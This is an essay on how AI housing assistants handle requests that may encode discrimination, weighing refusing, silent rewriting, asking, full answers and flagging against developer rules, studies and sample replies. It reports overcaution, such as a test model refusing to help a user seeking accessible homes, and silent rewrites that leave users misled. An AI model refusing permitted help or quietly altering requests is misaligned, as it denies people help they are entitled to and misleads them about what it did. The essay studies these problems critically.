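OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has two examples in which a user asks for an ad for a roommate in Brooklyn, "someone fun and active". If the user adds "no white people", the model should say that it can't include a racial exclusion and write the ad without it. If the user adds "no parents", the model should write the ad as asked, and refusing counts as a mistake.

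The Fair Housing Act protects both race and familial status, so it does not draw this line. The second example is easier to defend if the ad is for a roommate rather than a tenant, because an appeals court held in the Roommates.com case that the Act does not cover the choice of a roommate. But a landlord who advertised a whole apartment with the words "no parents" would be breaking the law, and a model that had learned from the example that such wording is harmless would help him write the ad.

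OpenAI also told its models to assume good intentions when a user's purpose is unclear, and never to ask about the purpose in order to decide whether to refuse. But once a user reveals an illegal purpose, the model should refuse even if it would have given someone else the same information. For example, it should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter for someone who merely asks how big it would be, but not for someone who wants to know how much explosive to buy.

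A housing assistant could apply this rule to a request for phrases that discourage families. It should give the list to a trainer who teaches leasing staff what to avoid, but not to a landlord who wants to use the phrases. The rule helps less with a buyer who wants no Muslim neighbors, because his reasons for choosing a home are not illegal and a list of streets is not obviously hateful content. Mowshowitz notes that the highest-ranking rules in the 2026 version put more emphasis on obeying applicable laws, which also helps more with the landlord than with the buyer.

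Under another of the 2025 rules, models should usually translate or correct text that the user has already written, even if they would not write it themselves, because the user already has it. That reasoning is weak for advertisements, since a Spanish translation of "adults only" can put off parents who would never have read the English version. The rule against helping with illegal conduct should still stop the model, but only if the model recognizes that the phrase is illegal.

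Anthropic relies more on its model's judgment. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, it suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the response that works best across the group. This suits requests for a "safe area" well, since nearly everyone who makes one wants less crime. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming bad intent on thin evidence and lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical advice.

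Anthropic tells Claude to refuse when an operator wants it to discriminate illegally against *users*. That explicitly protects a parent who is chatting with a landlord's leasing assistant, but not one who never starts the chat because the advertisement discouraged her. Her protection depends on Claude's more general duty to weigh harm to third parties.

Developers also publish usage policies, which bind customers rather than models. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bars customers from automating high-stakes decisions about housing or employment without human review. Anthropic and Google have similar rules. A customer whose leasing chatbot rejected applicants on its own could therefore break the developer's terms as well as the law. These policies mainly cover decisions, though, and offer little guidance on describing a neighborhood.

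None of these documents guarantees what a model will do. OpenAI acknowledged in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models did not yet fully follow the rules, partly because training can lag behind them or teach something unintended.

### Five ways to answer one request

An assistant has more choices than refusing, rewriting and flagging. Suppose someone asks for "a safe area near my office".

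| Response | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Refuse | Says that it can't discuss the safety of neighborhoods |
| Rewrite | Treats the request as "an area with few burglaries near my office" and answers that |
| Flag | Marks the request as possibly discriminatory, whether or not it answers |
| Ask | Asks what "safe" means to the user |
| Answer in full | Gives the crime and traffic figures it would give anyone, with sources |

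An assistant can combine these. For example, it could answer in full and then ask whether the user cares more about burglary or traffic.

### Refusing

A refusal is quick and predictable, and it is right when complying in any form would cause harm. If a landlord asks an assistant to rank applicants by how foreign their names sound, no version of that ranking is acceptable.

In 2024, Zillow considered a harder case, the question "what is a good neighborhood for Latino families in Seattle". It noted that an assistant could steer by naming mostly Latino neighborhoods or by naming neglected ones. For human agents, it suggested a stock reply that avoids both kinds of steering by declining to help and telling clients they are free to do their own research.

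But the person asking is quite likely to be a Latino parent, and a refusal leaves her with no information about schools, parks or rents. She may turn to a forum, or to another assistant that makes no effort to avoid steering. The assistant could have given her all those facts without choosing any place by who lives there.

Zillow saw a similar problem when its cautious test prompt led a model to refuse to help a user looking for accessible homes. The refusal listed nine protected traits, including disability, as the reason. Zillow warned that such refusals could alienate users "who already face barriers".

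A refusal also does little to protect third parties when the user can easily do the task alone. A landlord who gets no help with his advertisement may write "no kids" himself, perhaps without knowing that it is illegal.

#### How users react

Experiments suggest that people mind a bare refusal more than one that gives them something useful. *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one about technical limits and one about company policies. Participants found a brief refusal without a reason the most frustrating and least useful, and generally liked refusals that pointed them to something the model could do.

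In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people judged 3,840 pairs of queries and responses, eight each, with varying motives behind the queries. A partial answer, which gave general information but left out the details needed to act on it, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The motive made almost no difference to how people felt about the response.

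In the same study, nine language models rarely gave partial answers without being told to. Six *reward models*, the programs that score answers during training, also scored partial answers too low. A developer who relies on such scores may therefore train an assistant to refuse outright when a partial answer would have annoyed people less.

These results support telling the parent what the assistant can provide instead of reciting the law to her. They do not show that partial answers are better for everyone, because the participants judged how a response felt to its recipient. A landlord might like an advertisement that hints at "no children" more politely, but such ratings would not include the views of the parents it deters.

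OpenAI has tried to train models to respond with something between full help and refusal. Its paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes judging whether the model's answer is safe instead of sorting requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Training rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits, which may mean explaining what it won't do and offering an alternative. This method suits coded requests because developers can check an answer for steering without knowing what the user intended.

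#### When listing sites withheld crime data

Several large listing sites once chose to withhold crime data from all users. In late 2021, Realtor.com announced that it had removed all crime data from its site as part of its commitment to fair housing. Redfin, which had considered adding such data, decided not to and argued that no real estate site should show it. Trulia removed its crime data a week later, according to HUD.

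Christian Taubman, then Redfin's chief growth officer, argued that buyers want to know whether they will be safe, which the available data could not show. Many crimes go unreported, so the figures are incomplete. He thought inaccurate figures could reinforce racial bias, which made them especially dangerous in a country with a long history of racist housing practices.

HUD replied in its 2026 letter that removing the data leaves people less able to make informed decisions, and that crime matters to buyers of every race. It also argued that people who treat any talk of crime as a racial matter are themselves relying on a stereotype.

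Redfin was right about the limits of police data, but buyers who can't see the figures will still form opinions. Quillian and Pager's surveys suggest that these opinions will often be too harsh on Black neighborhoods, and leaving the figures off a website does nothing to correct them. If a measure is incomplete, that is a reason to explain its limits and perhaps show a second measure beside it.

Research on hiring shows that hiding a relevant fact can backfire. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants' advantage in callbacks grew from 7 percent to 43 percent. Some employers who could no longer see an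 applicant's record apparently guessed at it from the applicant's race.

Buyers may not behave like employers, and nobody seems to have measured whether the missing crime data changed where people bought homes. Still, the hiring result is a good reason not to assume that withholding information reduces discrimination.

A listing site can leave out a crime map without comment, and most visitors won't notice. But an assistant asked directly about burglary has to say something, and the user may hear "I can't discuss that" as a warning about the neighborhood.

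### Rewriting

In an open rewrite, the assistant tells the user which question it is answering. OpenAI's reply to the "no white people" request is one example. If a user asks for somewhere "safe", the assistant could say it compared burglaries per 1,000 homes, violent crimes per 1,000 residents and pedestrians hit by cars, and name the agency and year for each figure.

How a crime rate is calculated affects which places look dangerous. A downtown district with 5,000 residents, 40,000 commuters and 100 robberies a year would have 20 robberies per 1,000 residents, but only about 2.2 per 1,000 people present on a working day. If an assistant gave the first figure without explanation, the district would look about nine times as dangerous as it would with the second.

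An operator should settle these choices in advance and use the same measures for everyone. Otherwise, an assistant might mention robberies when describing one district and parks when describing another.

#### Does a silent rewrite deceive the user?

Every assistant interprets what people ask, and it doesn't need to announce most of its interpretations. If a user asks for something "near" the office and the assistant searches within 30 minutes' travel, it hasn't misled the user, especially if it shows the travel times.

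A silent rewrite misleads the user when it drops something they asked for. Suppose a buyer asks for "streets with no Muslims", and the assistant removes "with no Muslims" before searching and returns an ordinary list. The assistant has said nothing false, but the buyer will wrongly believe that the list meets his condition.

Doing this anyway has some merit. The buyer gets no help with his prejudice, nobody has to argue with him, and he doesn't learn which words trigger a refusal. He also has a weak claim to an assistant's help in avoiding Muslims.

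An assistant that silently rewrites requests will also rewrite some it has misunderstood. A Muslim renter who asks for "a strong Muslim community" might get a general list of suburbs and never learn that the assistant ignored the part she cared about most. If the assistant tells her it changed her request, she can explain that she wants a mosque and a halal butcher nearby.

In 2022, OpenAI changed how its image generator DALL·E 2 handled requests for pictures of people that did not specify race or sex, so that the results would be more varied. The aim was reasonable, but users did not see what the system had done to their requests. Some worked it out by asking for a person holding a sign without specifying the sign's text, and got signs with words such as "black" or "female" on them.

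Developers' rules now mostly favor openness. In 2025, OpenAI told its models not to apply higher-ranking instructions quietly in a way that misleads the user, except for instructions explicitly marked confidential. In the 2026 version of its rules, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI warns that a model risks paternalism if it "privately decides" what someone really wants. In its constitution, Anthropic treats it as dishonest to give a weaker answer while pretending otherwise.

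The assistant can usually explain how it handled the request in one sentence, such as "I've compared these areas by crime and travel time, not by who lives there." Both a parent and a prejudiced buyer would then know what they are getting.

#### Does the neutral version still carry the bias?

A neutral question can still produce a biased list, as when a cutoff on police reports removes most of a city's Black neighborhoods. A cutoff also exaggerates small differences. If the limit is 10 reports per 1,000 residents, a neighborhood with 9.9 stays on the list and one with 10.1 drops off.

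School ratings have the same weakness. Hasan and Kumar found in *Digitization and Divergence* that house prices, incomes and the racial make-up of communities diverged faster in parts of the United States where online school ratings became available, apparently because richer and better-educated families were better able to use them. The ratings increased segregation even though they were open to everyone and nobody had to mention race.

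That is good evidence that equal information is not a complete solution, but it does not show that assistants should hide school data. Which measure they show may matter more. Houston and Henig (2023), in *The "Good" Schools*, asked a national sample of American parents to choose among three elementary schools in the same district. Some parents saw average test scores, some saw how much pupils had improved, and some saw both. Parents who saw only the improvement figures made choices that would reduce segregation, but those who saw both did not consistently do so.

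Average scores partly reflect how well-off the pupils' families are, while improvement better reflects what the school contributes. An assistant could put the improvement figures first, though Houston and Henig's result suggests that adding the averages underneath might cancel much of the benefit. Leaving out the averages would be hard to justify to a parent who asked for them, so an operator may have to accept some of this effect in order to answer honestly.

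The operator can reduce the effect by showing figures instead of applying cutoffs, so that a district with slightly more burglaries stays on the list. It can also check which neighborhoods its default measures exclude, and replace those measures if others describe safety equally well and exclude fewer places.

### Asking a question

"Safe" can mean many things, so it seems natural for the assistant to ask what the user means. A parent worried about traffic doesn't need burglary figures, and a short question would save the user and the assistant some trouble.

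The assistant can ask a question that helps it answer, such as "Are you more concerned about burglary, traffic or walking at night?" If it asks "Why do you want to live away from a mosque?", the user has to prove he isn't prejudiced, and a prejudiced user can just say "parking". OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed the first kind of question but not the second, at least when the assistant would use the reply to decide whether to refuse.

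Even a friendly question can be unfair if the assistant asks it of only some people. A Christian who asks for homes near a church might get a list at once, while a Muslim who asks for homes near a mosque first has to explain why. Each question takes only a few seconds to answer, but the Muslim user will learn to expect extra scrutiny.

Answering first and asking afterward is often better. The assistant can give crime and traffic figures for several areas, then offer more detail on whichever matters most. The user gets something useful even if she never replies. For unclear requests in general, OpenAI similarly recommended giving a robust answer or a safe guess, stating any assumptions, and asking questions where appropriate.

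### Giving everyone the same full answer

If everyone who asks about safety gets the same figures in the same form, the assistant doesn't have to detect prejudice, because a prejudiced buyer learns only what a parent would. HUD and the National Association of Realtors both support this approach for human real estate agents.

The buyer may use true figures as an excuse to avoid a Black neighborhood, but he could have found them on the police department's website, and withholding them from him would mean withholding them from the parent too. The case is harder if he states his motive, for example by writing, "I don't want Black neighbors, so what are the burglary rates?" HUD's reasoning would allow an agent to answer with the usual figures. OpenAI's bomb example suggests the opposite, because helping after someone has announced a bad purpose looks like an endorsement.

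An assistant can say that it won't use race to choose or compare neighborhoods, and then give the burglary rates as it would to anyone. The rates may contradict what the user assumed. This differs from the bomb request, where the figure the user asked for would directly help him do harm.

Giving every user the same information helps much less when the user wants the assistant to *do* something. A landlord who wants an advertisement, a shortlist or instructions for a leasing chatbot is not asking for facts, so the assistant has no standard set of facts to give him. It has to consider how its work would affect applicants.

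### Flagging

An assistant can flag a problem to the user, the operator or a human reviewer, and the risks grow as more people see the flag.

Flagging the request to the user is mild and can work well. In 2016 Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, changed its form for reporting crime and suspicious activity after complaints about racial profiling. A user who mentioned someone's race had to add other details, such as clothing, before posting. By Nextdoor's own figures, racial profiling in posts fell by about 75 percent in its tests, though some users may just have switched to vaguer language. Even so, the new form made users describe what they had seen without accusing them of racism.

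An assistant could tell a landlord who wants to advertise for "mature tenants": "That phrase may discourage families with children, which is illegal in most American housing. Do you want to describe the building instead?" If he didn't know the rule, he can now follow it. The same kind of notice would insult a parent who asked for a safe area, because she has done nothing that needs correcting.

Flagging requests to the operator can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single conversation. If one property manager's requests keep producing language that excludes families, a compliance officer should probably know. But the operator of a leasing chatbot may be the landlord who wrote the discriminatory instruction, so the company that supplied the software also needs a way to notice the pattern.

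The model is a poor choice for reporting people. In 2025, OpenAI told its models not to enforce law or morality and not to blow the whistle on their own initiative. The company separately monitored conversations for misuse and said that, after human review, it might refer a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. Housing discrimination would rarely come close to that standard.

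Human reviewers can correct a classifier's mistakes, but they have to read private conversations to do it. Someone who asks for "somewhere safe, if you know what I mean" may be hiding from a former partner. If the assistant flags her request, a stranger at the company could learn where she plans to move and why. When real coded requests are rare, most flags could be wrong, and reviewers could mostly be reading about innocent people.

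Mistaken flags may also affect some groups more than others. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when Black Americans wrote them. A housing classifier with the same bias would send more Black home seekers' conversations to reviewers, even though it was meant to protect them from discrimination.

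A stored flag can reveal sensitive information even if nobody reads the whole conversation. For example, a record that a user wanted to live near a mosque suggests that she is Muslim. European law gives extra protection to data about religion, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that this protection can also cover data that reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly. An operator that kept these records in Europe would need a good legal basis.

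Operators can limit the harm from flagging by counting flags without storing names, deleting individual records quickly, and taking no action against a home seeker over an ambiguous phrase. They can reserve human review for people who control homes or jobs and have made an explicit request or many borderline ones. Anyone who loses access to a service because of a flag should be able to see the reason and appeal.

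### Four sample replies

The places, prices and crime figures in these replies are invented. Each reply assumes that the assistant has no earlier messages to go on.

#### A parent who wants a safe area

The parent asks for a safe area for two young children, with two-bedroom apartments under $2,400 and no more than 40 minutes from downtown.

> Three areas fit your budget and travel time. Eastbrook had 6 burglaries per 1,000 homes, 3 violent crimes per 1,000 residents, and 2 children hit by cars in five years. On the same measures, Millside had 9 burglaries, 2 violent crimes, and no children hit by cars, and Harbor Row had 11 burglaries, 3 violent crimes, and 1 child hit by a car. Millside has the least violent crime and the best traffic record, while Eastbrook has the fewest burglaries. The figures come from the city police and transport departments for the latest years available and leave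 out unreported crimes. I can also compare playgrounds or the walk to school.

The parent learns that no area is best on everything, and can decide what matters to her. The answer is longer than "Try Millside", but she can check its reasoning. Harbor Row's residents benefit because the assistant hasn't dropped their area over a slightly higher burglary rate.

A buyer who meant "white" by "safe" would get the same reply. He could still reject Harbor Row for his own reasons, but the assistant would not have ruled it out for him or confirmed his assumptions.

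#### A worshipper who wants a mosque nearby

This renter wants a one-bedroom apartment within a 15-minute walk of a mosque.

> These apartments are close enough:
>
> - **18 Alder Street:** $1,650 a month, 6 minutes' walk from the Alder Street mosque
> - **4 Canal Court:** $1,580 a month, 11 minutes from the same mosque
> - **72 Station Road:** $1,490 a month, 14 minutes from the Westgate Islamic Center
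>
> If you already attend a mosque, I can measure the walk from there if you tell me which one it is.

The renter gets what he asked for, without a fair housing notice or a question about his religion. The assistant also makes its closing offer without guessing which branch of Islam he belongs to. Other people can still see and rent these apartments, so nobody else loses a home.

When a renter asks for homes near a mosque, the main risk is that the assistant will remember him as "Muslim" and steer him toward Muslim areas in his next search, when he only wants a shorter commute. The assistant should use the mosque as a location for the first search and not infer his tastes from it.

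#### A buyer who wants no mosque nearby

The buyer wants a three-bedroom house for up to $450,000, "not near a mosque".

> I won't exclude homes because they are near a mosque, but here are all five three-bedroom houses within your budget, with the commute for each. If you want to avoid traffic, noise or parking problems, I can check every address for them, including addresses near churches, schools and stadiums.

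A buyer concerned about Friday parking gets a better search than the one he asked for, because it also covers the church down the road. He may feel a little misjudged, but the assistant has not called him prejudiced or demanded a reason. A buyer who dislikes Muslims gets an ordinary list and no help narrowing it. Someone selling a house beside the mosque keeps a potential buyer, and the assistant does not treat the Muslims who live there as a drawback.

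Some people will find this reply paternalistic, since the buyer is free to choose his own home and any map will show him the mosques. It may also seem inconsistent, because the assistant told the worshipper how far each apartment was from a mosque. The assistant should answer factual questions about an address, such as whether there is a mosque nearby, because it would answer them for anyone else. But it should not choose homes for the buyer in order to avoid a religion.

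He could get around that line by asking about all five houses in turn. The assistant would then give him everything he needs to do the filtering himself. This is a weakness, but fixing it would mean hiding the location of mosques from some users based on what the assistant thought of them.

#### A landlord who wants no families

This landlord asks for an advertisement for a two-bedroom apartment and wants it to include "no families".

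> I can't include "no families" because that is illegal discrimination against people with children in nearly all US rental housing. Here is an ad without it: *Two-bedroom apartment on the second floor, with a balcony, a washer and dryer, and one parking space. Available March 1. Contact us to arrange a viewing.* If you're worried about noise or damage, I can suggest lease terms that apply to every tenant. Different rules may apply if the building is legally designated as housing for older people, in which case a local lawyer could advise you.

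If the assistant rewrites the advertisement and explains why it removed "no families", the landlord gets an advertisement he can use and learns about a rule he could have been sued for breaking. Parents who read the advertisement have no reason to think they are unwelcome. A refusal would leave him to write the original version himself. A silent rewrite would probably fail too, because he would notice that "no families" was missing and add it.

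The landlord also learns from the explanation what to hide. He may publish the clean advertisement and then tell every parent who calls that the apartment is taken. An assistant that only wrote the advertisement can't prevent this, but it should not offer screening questions that would make it easier.

If a landlord gives a leasing chatbot a coded instruction to turn parents away, the chatbot should do more than reply politely. It should ignore the instruction and offer parents viewings on the same terms as everyone else, and the supplier should have a person review the account. If the chatbot has already turned parents away, its logs may be the only practical way to find them while they are still looking for a home.
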